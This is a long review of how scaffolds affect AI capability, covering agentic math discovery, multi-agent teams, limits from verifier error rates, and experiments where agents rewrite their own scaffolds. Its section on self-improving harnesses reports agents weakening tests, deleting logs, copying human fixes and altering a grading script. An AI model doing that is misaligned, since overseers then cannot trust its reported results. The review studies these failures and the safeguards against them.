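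In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released FirstProof, ten problems from their own research with unpublished solutions. Aletheia, run with two different models, solved six if we count the better result and accept the majority opinion of experts. According to Feng and colleagues, publicly available models had solved two without a specialist scaffold. The gap can't be credited to the scaffold alone, because the underlying models also differed.

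### DeepMind's number-theory results

On 2 December 2026, DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average across certain kinds of number systems. The new proof covers systems made by adding the square root of a negative number. It shows that their class groups contain, on average, exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity, as Cohen and Lenstra predicted. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for three in 1971, but for five they hadn't even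 shown that the average was bounded.

Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes the discovery to Cogentic, a system that coordinates several agents and used an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work and also used Aletheia 2. Cogentic wrote the main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

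Neither account includes figures for Gemini 4 working alone, so it is impossible to separate the contributions of the model, the team of agents and Pagano. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes six papers from 25 November that Cogentic wrote without a mathematician's guidance, using only the original problem statements. One improves the best rigorous bound, set in 1992, on the time needed to factor large numbers with a randomised method. The report does not compare these results with Gemini 4 alone either. A useful test would give a single agent the same model, problem statements and computing budget.

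### Cheap checks and many attempts

In all these tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and a failed attempt wastes little except computation. FunSearch could fail in 136 of 140 runs and still be useful because its evaluator could detect the successes. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) point out in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that both the Olympiad loop and Aletheia rely on the simple strategy of keeping candidate solutions, expanding them and using checks to remove bad ones.

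Some checks are much more reliable than others. A program can count the points in a cap set without error, and Lean can verify that a formal proof follows from its assumptions. Aletheia's checker is a language model, and most of the Erdős solutions it approved were wrong, partly because even a good checker lets through many errors when correct answers are rare. Mathematicians spent weeks finding the good ones. Lean couldn't have caught all the mistakes either, since 50 of the solutions were valid but answered the wrong question.

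### A test on scientific tasks

In much of science, results are hard to check and attempts are limited. A chemist trying to identify an unknown substance has a limited sample and no answer key. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on this kind of work in eight simulated domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as working out which ions were in a solution or how a hidden circuit was wired.

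The team ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds each, the simple ReAct loop and one that used structured tool calls, for more than 25,000 runs in total. It used separate test questions to measure each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain, then fitted an equation that predicted success from these abilities, the task and the scaffold. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the equation could explain, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

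The runs showed why the model mattered so much. The agents failed to use evidence they had collected in 68% of runs, and they revised a belief after a result contradicted it in only 26%. The researchers also tried inserting part of an earlier successful run into the agent's history. On the procedural tasks, one or two correct steps could improve results. On the tasks that required testing hypotheses, the insertion made no difference until it contained almost the entire solution.

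The 1.5% figure covers only the difference between two fairly simple scaffolds, neither of which had an independent checker like Aletheia's. As in the earlier studies of variation, it also depends on which models were compared, and GPT-4o was over a year older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffolds alone can't repair the agents' reasoning. Their experiment with partial solutions gives this some support, but to justify such a broad conclusion they would need to test scaffolds that force an agent to check its hypotheses.

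### Adding more agents

Cogentic and Aletheia both divide work among several agents, but more agents don't always help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the scaffold combines their answers. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns and reviews work. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with one another. A hybrid team has a leader and some direct discussion between members. All the systems used the same tools and prompts, and each team had the same total step limit as a single agent.

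The changes below are relative to the single agent's average score, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% on the financial tasks counts as +80.8%.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Bug fixes | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
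| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average effect across all the teams and tasks was −0.3%, but the effect varied widely. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another studies the news and a third assesses the effect on operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft suits a team less well because it is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent can look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the object. A team might assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent can already see, and so use up its budget on messages.

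Teams were also less efficient than a single agent, with overhead ranging from 58% for independent teams to 515% for hybrid ones. Kim and colleagues equate this with 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. Errors spread most in independent teams, which had no step for checking the agents' answers before the scaffold combined them.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table fits this rule only loosely. Decentralised teams helped a little with office work, where the single agent scored well above 45%, and no team helped much with command-line tasks, where the single agent scored well below it. Whether a task divides into separate parts seems to be a better predictor of whether extra agents help. The bug-fixing and command-line results are uncertain because each combination of model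 and team attempted only 20 tasks.

These models came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may work better in teams, as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash did when it had a deadline instead of a token limit. A team can be worthwhile when someone needs a result quickly and has computation to spare, even if it would do worse than a single model on an equal budget.

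## Does theory set a ceiling on what scaffolding can do?

Experiments cover only scaffolds that people have built, but the theory of computation can show that some tasks are impossible for every scaffold of a given kind. In principle, the theory places few limits on what a scaffolded model can compute. The tighter limit comes from probability and depends on how often the scaffold accepts a wrong answer.

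### Any computation, one small step at a time

Because its context window is limited, a language model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Such a machine can't check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match, because it would eventually run out of states for counting the open ones.

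*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proved that an external memory removes this limit. The scaffold connected Flan-U-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, to a table that stored text under names. In each cycle, the scaffold fetched a prompt from the table, filled in some stored values and called the model. It then searched the reply for new values to store, including the next prompt.

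Schuurmans wrote prompts that made this system imitate a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. A universal one can run any computer program, given enough tape and time. The machine in the proof has 15 states and two symbols, so the model receives at most 30 different prompts. Schuurmans checked the reply to each, which guaranteed that the whole simulation was exact. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later showed that a model can simulate a universal Turing machine just by generating text, without the external memory.

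This kind of universality has little to do with practical ability. Each call to the very large model changed one symbol and moved one place along the tape, which an ordinary processor does almost instantly. The proof also holds only if every reply is correct. That is easy to check for 30 prompts, but an agent on a real project receives prompts that nobody has tested, and its errors compound.

The model's part in the simulation was also trivial, since it only evaluated simple if-then statements, which a few lines of ordinary code could do. A universal computer could run a program for AGI if one existed, but being universal doesn't help anyone write that program. So these theorems don't support the 2023 prediction that GPT-4 would be enough.

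### Finding a route with a simple question

Gai and colleagues studied the narrower question of whether a model can learn to do in one pass what a scaffold does with many calls. Their main theorem is about finding a path through a network.

Suppose a driver has a map of one-way streets and wants to know whether any route leads from the depot to a customer. The map is a grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever a street runs directly from one junction to another. Each time the scaffold queries the model, it checks only whether a street runs directly from one given junction to another. It starts at the depot, finds every junction one street away, then every new junction one street from those, and continues until it finds no more. With 1,000 junctions, this takes at most a million queries and a few thousand bits of memory.

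A model without the scaffold has to work out the answer from the whole map. Computer scientists sort such problems by difficulty into complexity classes. Each class in the table contains the ones above it, and "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Those that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates |
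| TC⁰ | The same, but the circuit may also use gates that count whether enough of their inputs are on |
| NL | Yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess, where one lucky series of guesses is enough for a yes |
| P | Yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time |

Looking up one street is in AC⁰. Deciding whether a route exists is in NL, because a program could guess the route street by street while storing little more than its current junction. This problem is also one of the hardest in NL, since a simple circuit can translate any other NL problem into a question about routes.

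Language models are usually transformers, a type of neural network with a fixed number of layers. Earlier work showed that under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a network can't compute anything outside TC⁰. Most theorists believe that some NL problems lie outside TC⁰, though no one has proved this. If they are right, no single network of this kind can answer the route question for maps of every size.

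A model that reasons only briefly before it answers is still confined to TC⁰. Gai and colleagues consider reasoning whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which might mean 20 tokens for a map of a million bits. If each token is a yes or a no, there are only about a million possible transcripts, and a circuit could check them all in parallel with two extra layers.

The theorem explains how a simple loop can add computing power, but that power comes from the search program, and the model only looks up entries in a grid. The theorem also concerns one fixed network and maps of unlimited size, so a large enough network might still handle every map a driver will need.

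### Training a model to replace its scaffold

Gai and colleagues looked for a similar gap in competition mathematics, using the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Their scaffold arranges calls to the model in a tree. In the largest version, the model writes 64 solutions, then combines them in groups of four into 16 new solutions, those into four, and those into a final answer, using one call for each solution it writes. With these 85 calls, it solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with about 31% in a single attempt.

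The team then used transcripts of successful runs to train copies of the same model to write out the whole process in one go. These copies levelled off at about 36%. Training more of the model's weights added only about 2 points, but switching to a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

This is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem. The students wrote long transcripts, so the theorem about short reasoning doesn't apply to them. Their accuracy collapsed on the deepest trees, perhaps because the transcripts for those trees are very long and hard to learn. A 4-billion-parameter model is also probably better at mathematics to begin with, so it could catch up without learning to imitate the tree.

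The team's experiments with tiny models, trained from scratch on puzzles, are easier to interpret. They support two ways of doing without the scaffold:

- **A larger model.** In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the largest students beat a smaller model that used a backtracking scaffold. With a different search scaffold, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13 as the students grew, but never closed.
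- **Longer reasoning.** On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, models that had learned to write out 18 steps or fewer did worse than they did with a scaffold. Models that wrote out 19 or 20 steps did just as well without one.

Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before answering, so they already use the second route. But the scaffold may still be more practical when the search is long. Gai and colleagues also tested QED-Nano, a small model specially trained to write proofs. It showed no clear benefit from trees of five to seven calls but did benefit from a tree of 40 calls, whose full transcript was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times what fits in the model's context window.

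### What retries can achieve when the checker makes mistakes

The route-finding scaffold never gets a wrong answer from its model. Most scaffolds do, and have to decide which answers to keep. Suppose each attempt is right with probability q. The checker passes every right answer, but it also passes a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- The answer is right and the scaffold accepts it, with probability q.
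- The answer is wrong but the scaffold accepts it, with probability (1 − q)f.
- The answer is wrong and the scaffold rejects it, with probability (1 − q)(1 − f).

After a rejection, the scaffold tries again with the same chances as before. Rejections therefore affect how long it takes to accept an answer, but not how likely that answer is to be right. However many retries the scaffold is allowed, the accepted answer is right with probability

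q / (q + (1 − q)f).

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general version and calls this limit the precision ceiling. In terms of odds, passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1/f. A checker that passes 10% of wrong answers improves the odds tenfold, which is plenty for a good model and far too little for a bad one:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Checker passes 10% of wrong answers | Passes 1% | Passes 0.1% |
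|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 98% | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.998% |

In the top left case, the scaffold accepts an answer after about nine attempts on average, and that answer is usually wrong. Allowing a million attempts wouldn't help. This problem is separate from the small gains in coverage on hard questions, because here the model can produce the right answer but the scaffold can't identify it. In Iyengar's example from competition mathematics, a small Llama model eventually produced a right answer to 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

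The ceiling disappears if f is zero. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats proof checkers as this kind of perfect verifier. With such a verifier, a model that succeeds once in a million attempts can still be useful to someone who can run enough attempts.

Even then, somebody has to state the right problem. Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that a mistake in translating a theorem into Lean could lead the computer to verify a different theorem. Retries add to this risk if the model writes a new statement on every attempt, but not if a person writes the statement once and checks it carefully.

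### Raising the ceiling

An obvious remedy is to check each answer more than once. If three checks each pass 10% of wrong answers, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of wrong answers will pass all three. That raises the 1% model in the table from 9.2% to 91%.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves a related result for majority votes. If a check gives the right verdict on every answer at least two-thirds of the time, the majority of N independent checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). By this rather cautious bound, 83 checks are enough to bring the chance of error below 1%. The checks must be repeated on the same answer, and generating new answers until one passes a single check doesn't have the same effect.

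Real checkers tend to make the same mistakes, however. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of them were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one increased the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter and raised the final success rate by up to 4.8 points. Extra checks help if most judges would catch the mistake, but otherwise they can let more wrong answers through.

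The error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. On the short programming problems of HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model probably makes subtler mistakes. Switching to a better model therefore raises q but may also raise f, so a developer needs to measure the checker's error rate again.

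A scaffold can do much better by checking the work in stages. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each right 63% of the time, so it gets the whole task right about 1% of the time. Checking only the finished work, with f at 10%, gives the 9% in the table. If an equally good checker judges each step before the next begins, each accepted step is right about 94% of the time, and the whole task about 57% of the time. This works only if the task divides into steps that a checker can judge separately, and research is often difficult to divide this way.

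The formula also assumes that a failed attempt has no effect on the next one. Many scaffolds show the model why its answer failed. This feedback can raise q, but it can also raise f, because the model may learn what gets past the checker without learning how to solve the problem.

### Why later successes deserve less trust

In practice, a scaffold works on a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and each rejected attempt suggests that the current task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They count 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs.

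Under these assumptions, a program that passes on the first attempt is right 83.5% of the time, compared with 58% for one that passes only on the second attempt and 42% for one that passes only on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the scaffold should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts are free. Unlimited retries would raise overall accuracy from 56% to about 72%, but many of the extra answers would be wrong.

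Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern when human experts rechecked mathematics solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts judged 28% of the solutions wrong on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Two language-model judges also found more errors on the harder problems, but on those that took five to eight attempts, one judged only 24.4% of the solutions wrong and the other 12.6%.

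Stroebl and colleagues measured how much this matters by running a much larger set of tests on programs that had passed the original tests of two benchmarks. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One wrong solution rounded decimals down to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained no decimals. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. Several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

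Assuming that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested in detail. With milder penalties, some models benefited from many more attempts. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the argument applies to any model with an imperfect checker.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. AISafety.info suggests that it may limit scaffolding, because a scaffold that uses more computation to satisfy its metric also searches harder for ways the metric differs from the real goal.

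The retry formula shows only a mild version of this. On a single task with fixed error rates, the chance of ending with a right answer levels off as retries increase, but it never falls. Many scaffolds instead generate a fixed number of answers and keep the highest-scoring one, and in these, generating more answers can make the result worse.

For example, suppose 30% of attempts are right and score 9 out of 10, while most wrong attempts score lower. One attempt in a thousand exploits a bug in the checker and gets a 10. With ten attempts, the scaffold picks a right answer 96% of the time. With 5,000 attempts, at least one almost always exploits the bug, so the scaffold picks a right answer less than 1% of the time. Iyengar proves that as attempts increase, this method's accuracy approaches the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores, whatever the checker's average accuracy.

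How much this matters depends on the scoring method. Iyengar tested one that combines many judges and reward models. On a mathematics benchmark, the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, much better than relying on the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, slightly worse than accepting an answer that one judge approved.

### Proved, conditional and empirical limits

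Some limits hold for any scaffold. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and adding a language model doesn't change that. Other limits depend on what the scaffold allows. Lu studied an agent that repaired small logic programs by changing their gates. Using the checker's counterexamples cut the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10, but the agent could still produce only 2,187 functions. When the agent could change only the bottom row of gates, it could produce just 81, and Lu proved that no search method could then reach some of the other functions.

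| Limit | Status |
|---|---|
| No scaffold can decide whether every program will stop | Proved |
| No search can find a solution that the scaffold's permissions rule out | Proved |
| Retries can't take accuracy above q / (q + (1 − q)f) | Proved, if attempts are independent and the error rates are fixed |
| A fixed-depth network with short reasoning can't decide every route question | Conditional on NL not fitting inside TC⁰ |
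| No scaffold can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time | Conditional on P ≠ NP |
| Same-sized students fall short of the scaffolded model | Empirical, for small models and particular scaffolds |
| Real checkers share mistakes, and accept more wrong answers on hard tasks | Empirical, and varies with the task and checker |

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. If a scaffold makes polynomially many calls to a model, and each call takes polynomial time, the whole system is a polynomial-time program. So if P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, some problems in NP are too hard for it in the worst case.

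Such conjectures can turn out to be false. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses OpenAI and Anthropic's recent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The refutation lowered computer scientist Scott Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. His confidence rose to 96% after the two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

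None of the general limits in the table implies that a scaffolded model must fall short of human ability. People can't solve the halting problem either, and they also accept wrong answers. For a model like GPT-4, the practical obstacle is that q is close to zero on hard enough tasks, so a scaffold needs an almost perfect checker or a way to divide the task into easier steps.

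## Can AI systems improve their own scaffolds, and does the improvement compound?

Most of the scaffolds described so far were written by people. But a scaffold is ordinary code, and language models are good at writing code, so an agent could write some of the scaffolding itself. The fastest scenarios of 2023 relied on this possibility, including Fowler's idea that better scaffolding might produce a self-improving system.

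### The condition for acceleration

The loop has four steps:

1. An agent reads a scaffold's code and the records of its past runs.
2. The agent proposes a change to the code.
3. A separate program runs the changed scaffold on a set of tasks and scores it.
4. If the score is higher, the new scaffold replaces the old one, and the loop starts again.

This can raise scores for a while even if the agent proposing the changes never gets better at it. For progress to accelerate, the improved agent has to take over the proposing and has to be better at it than its predecessor. Suppose the original agent would need Dₙ proposals to find the nth improvement of a given size, and the current agent needs only 1/Aₙ as many. The nth round then takes Dₙ / Aₙ proposals, and rounds get shorter only if

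Aₙ₊₁ / Aₙ > Dₙ₊₁ / Dₙ.

If each improvement is 20% harder to find than the last, but each also makes the agent 30% better at finding the next, then each takes about 8% fewer proposals than the one before. If the agent becomes only 10% better each time, each improvement takes about 9% more proposals, so progress slows even though the agent is still improving.

A system that scores higher on its tasks isn't necessarily better at improving scaffolds. A scaffold that helps a model diagnose diseases doesn't make it better at rewriting scaffolds, which is one reason researchers often test these systems on programming. Testing also limits the speed of improvement, because each candidate scaffold has to run on real tasks. Better proposals reduce the number of tests needed but don't make each test faster.

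### From the Self-Taught Optimizer to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) applies a code-improving program to its own code. It scores each version by the quality of the solutions that version produces, which is close to measuring A directly. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (2024), an agent writes new agents for a task, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write better ones, but it doesn't improve itself.

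Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used a single coding agent for both jobs. The agent started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a shell and a simple file editor. The system kept every version that could still edit code. In each round it picked one to modify, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent read the logs of its own benchmark runs, suggested a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version first attempted ten programming tasks, then more if it did well.

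Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The agents learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change. Its gains soon tapered off, while the self-modifying system kept improving. This is evidence that the improved agents were better at making improvements, but the original agent was easy to improve on. It scored 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas the same model scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent. The evolved agent reached 59.5% on 200 of the tasks, so most of its 40-point gain made up for a poor start. Replacing a crude file editor with a decent one probably makes an agent much better at rewriting its own code, but an agent can make that gain only once.

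Later systems changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants, because a high-scoring agent may not lead to better ones. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system rewrite the procedure it uses to make changes. An improver developed on paper reviewing and robotics made faster progress on grading mathematics than one starting from scratch. The transferred improver raised an existing grader's score from 0.670 to 0.700 in 200 rounds. This suggests that skill at improving scaffolds can carry over to a new field, although the gain was small.

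### Meta-Harness

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, to rewrite the scaffold. The agent can look through the code, scores and full run records of every earlier scaffold, and in the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files before each round of proposals. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds in a few hours.

| System and test | Best starting scaffold | Best result |
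|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot (programming in several languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Meta-Harness, text classification | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Meta-Harness, Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Haiku 4.5 | 33.7% | 37.6% |
| Meta-Harness, Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 76.4% |

The gains are much smaller when the search starts from a scaffold that people had already worked on. Opus 4.6 gained 1.7 points, which is between one and two of the 89 tasks, and Lee and colleagues searched and tested on those same tasks. On text classification, the average over three datasets rose mainly because accuracy on the criminal charges dataset went from 29% to 45%, while accuracy on a chemistry dataset fell by 2 points.

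Within four proposals, the search matched the final score of the next-best search method, which had made 60. Most of its advantage came from giving the proposing agent the full run records. On the examples used for the search, the best scaffold scored 56.7% when the agent had those records and 41.3% when it saw only code and scores. Writing many scaffolds independently and keeping the best one reached 44.2%.

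None of this tests whether the improvement compounds, because Claude Code stayed the same throughout. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough. If so, the improver got better through outside progress in coding agents, not through the loop.

### New tasks, new models and plain retries

A search that keeps whatever scores highest will keep some lucky results and some tricks that work only on the tasks used for scoring. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose by 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, but by 16.5 points on the full benchmark.

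Improvements transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the starting agent. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing a single file, so evolving on them may not have favored good tools for navigating a large project.

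Meta-Harness's text-classification scaffold averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed alternative. In mathematics, its method of finding similar solved problems raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which had not been used to develop it. But an ordinary keyword search scored within 1.3 points of it. The classification scaffold that Kim and colleagues got from Meta-Harness transferred less well.

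*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews a more severe failure, in which an unrestricted search got the highest score on its development tasks but gained almost nothing on different ones and more than doubled the tokens used per task. In another experiment, agents edited every part of a scaffold at once, and the result scored lower than the original on new command-line tasks. Agents have also copied human fixes from a project's version history, weakened tests and deleted logs. The remedies are mostly familiar from software engineering. Developers can change one module at a time, limit the size of edits, reject changes that make held-out tasks worse, and keep the grading program where the agent can't modify it.

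Even a scaffold that transfers has to be worth the effort of finding it. On command-line tasks, plain retries did better than rewriting the scaffold, and Wang and colleagues found the same when the agents saw no test results. Without those results, rewriting the scaffold lowered the average slightly, from 68.2% to 67.4%, while sampling five answers and letting the model choose one raised it to 72.3%. GPT-5.4 lost more than 5 points when it revised its scaffold using only its own judgement.

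However, a scaffold only has to be found once, whereas retries cost the same each time. If finding the scaffold took $1,000 of computation and it saves $1 per task, it pays for itself after 1,000 tasks. This is only true if the scaffold also helps on new tasks, and in this experiment the average gain on new tasks was zero.

The results on ARC-AGI-3's games were very different. With a budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only refine its play, and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its memory, tools and instructions. The same change raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 21.1 to 38.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell is enough for most of the command-line tasks that models can solve, while an unfamiliar game gives new tools more room to help and provides detailed feedback at every step. Both models clearly benefited from scaffolds they had built. But each scaffold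 was made for one game, so the experiment doesn't show that what an agent builds in one game makes it better at building tools for the next.

### Can a model build as good a scaffold for itself?

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had various models build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks came from four benchmarks of questions about what people believe and want, such as where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out. Each builder saw 195 of the 3,900 questions and could revise its scaffold any number of times before the final test.

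Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% and the larger GPT-5.4 averaged 61.9%. With the best AI-built scaffold, made by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini reached 91.2%. The best AI-built scaffolds put GPT-5.4-mini ahead of GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks, but a scaffold designed by people did better, at 93.9%.

Part of this improvement came from moving work out of the model and into code. In one benchmark, the answer depends on whether a character noticed a change, so a builder can write code that checks the story for this and works out the answer by rule. GPT-5.5's scaffolds scored 100% on this benchmark. Such code encodes the builder's understanding of the benchmark and would be little use for a different kind of question.

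Two of the models also built scaffolds for themselves. The table gives averages over repeated runs, so its figures are lower than those from the best single run.

| Model using the scaffold | No scaffold | Built by the same model | Built by the best builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8% | 68.1% | 87.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.1% | 87.2% | 92.3% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

GPT-5.4-mini gained half as much from its own scaffolds as from GPT-5.5's, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained about two-thirds as much from its own as from Opus 4.7's. The average also overstates how well GPT-5.4-mini builds scaffolds, because it includes the easy benchmark, where the model found the rule and scored 98%. On the other three, GPT-5.4-mini's own scaffolds added about 10 points, and almost nothing on one of them, while GPT-5.5's added 35.

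The number of times a builder tested its scaffold barely correlated with the final score (0.17), so more attempts didn't make up for a weaker builder. Longer reasoning did help. Scaffolds built by Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.1% at its lowest effort setting and 85.6% at its highest.

By contrast, an experiment in Shah and Kathrotia's review found that once a model could follow instructions reliably, its proposed edits helped about as much as those from a leading model. The tasks may explain the difference, because that experiment concerned updates to prompts and written skills, while Qian and colleagues' builders designed everything from scratch. If most competent agents find equally good edits, improving an agent barely raises A, and the loop slows down as soon as improvements become harder to find. If builders differ as much as they did in Qian and colleagues' study, better agents could speed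 up the search considerably. But that study got better builders by changing the model or making it reason for longer, and it didn't test whether a better scaffold has the same effect.

### A direct test of compounding

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing that in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their company, Weco AI, sells a research agent that people had developed over two years. They stripped an earlier version down to a simple starting agent and had the commercial agent rewrite it. The agent being rewritten ran on Gemini 3 Flash and worked on machine learning, algorithm design and scaffold design, with a fixed budget for each task. They used a private test set to decide whether to keep each change.

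Over eight days, the commercial agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the commercial agent's 0.749. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the first two took six proposals in total and the other five took about 16 each. The same agent proposed every change, so these intervals give a rough picture of how D grows. Improvements soon became harder to find, but there was no clear trend after that, at least with so few of them. Two other full runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

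The gains carried over to four other benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search. The final agent matched or beat the commercial one on all four. But the agent from step 47 did better than the final agent on two of them, so the last two rewrites did not improve results on every benchmark. Some of the higher score may not reflect better research, because one change fixed a grading script that gave a task no credit if one test case failed. Another change, a rule to avoid picking lucky results, never altered a choice.

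For what they call the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues then had the step-47 agent propose the changes. They ran it three times for 50 steps and compared it with three runs by the commercial agent, starting from the same code. The step-47 agent's average final score was 0.780, and the commercial agent's was 0.782. The step-47 agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the commercial agent. If that difference in speed is real, it would be large enough to satisfy the inequality unless improvements were becoming more than twice as hard to find. But the runs varied too much to tell, and the team considers the result inconclusive. More runs would have been too expensive.

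Passing the test also wouldn't establish acceleration, because an agent could be slightly better at making improvements while their difficulty grew faster than its ability. The test compared the step-47 agent with the commercial agent rather than with its own predecessor, so it can't show how much A rose from one version to the next.

There is good evidence that agents can keep improving scaffolds for many rounds with the model's weights fixed, and some evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine that replacing a crude improver with a better one helps. No experiment here shows the improvement steadily speeding up. The most likely reason is that a scaffold mainly removes obstacles, such as a bad editor or an overflowing prompt, and once those are gone, the quality of the proposed changes depends mostly on the model.

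### Training on successful runs

Training could remove that restriction. Developers could train the model on runs in which a scaffolded agent solved tasks that the model can't reliably solve alone. The next search would then start with a stronger model, which may be better at both using and building scaffolds.

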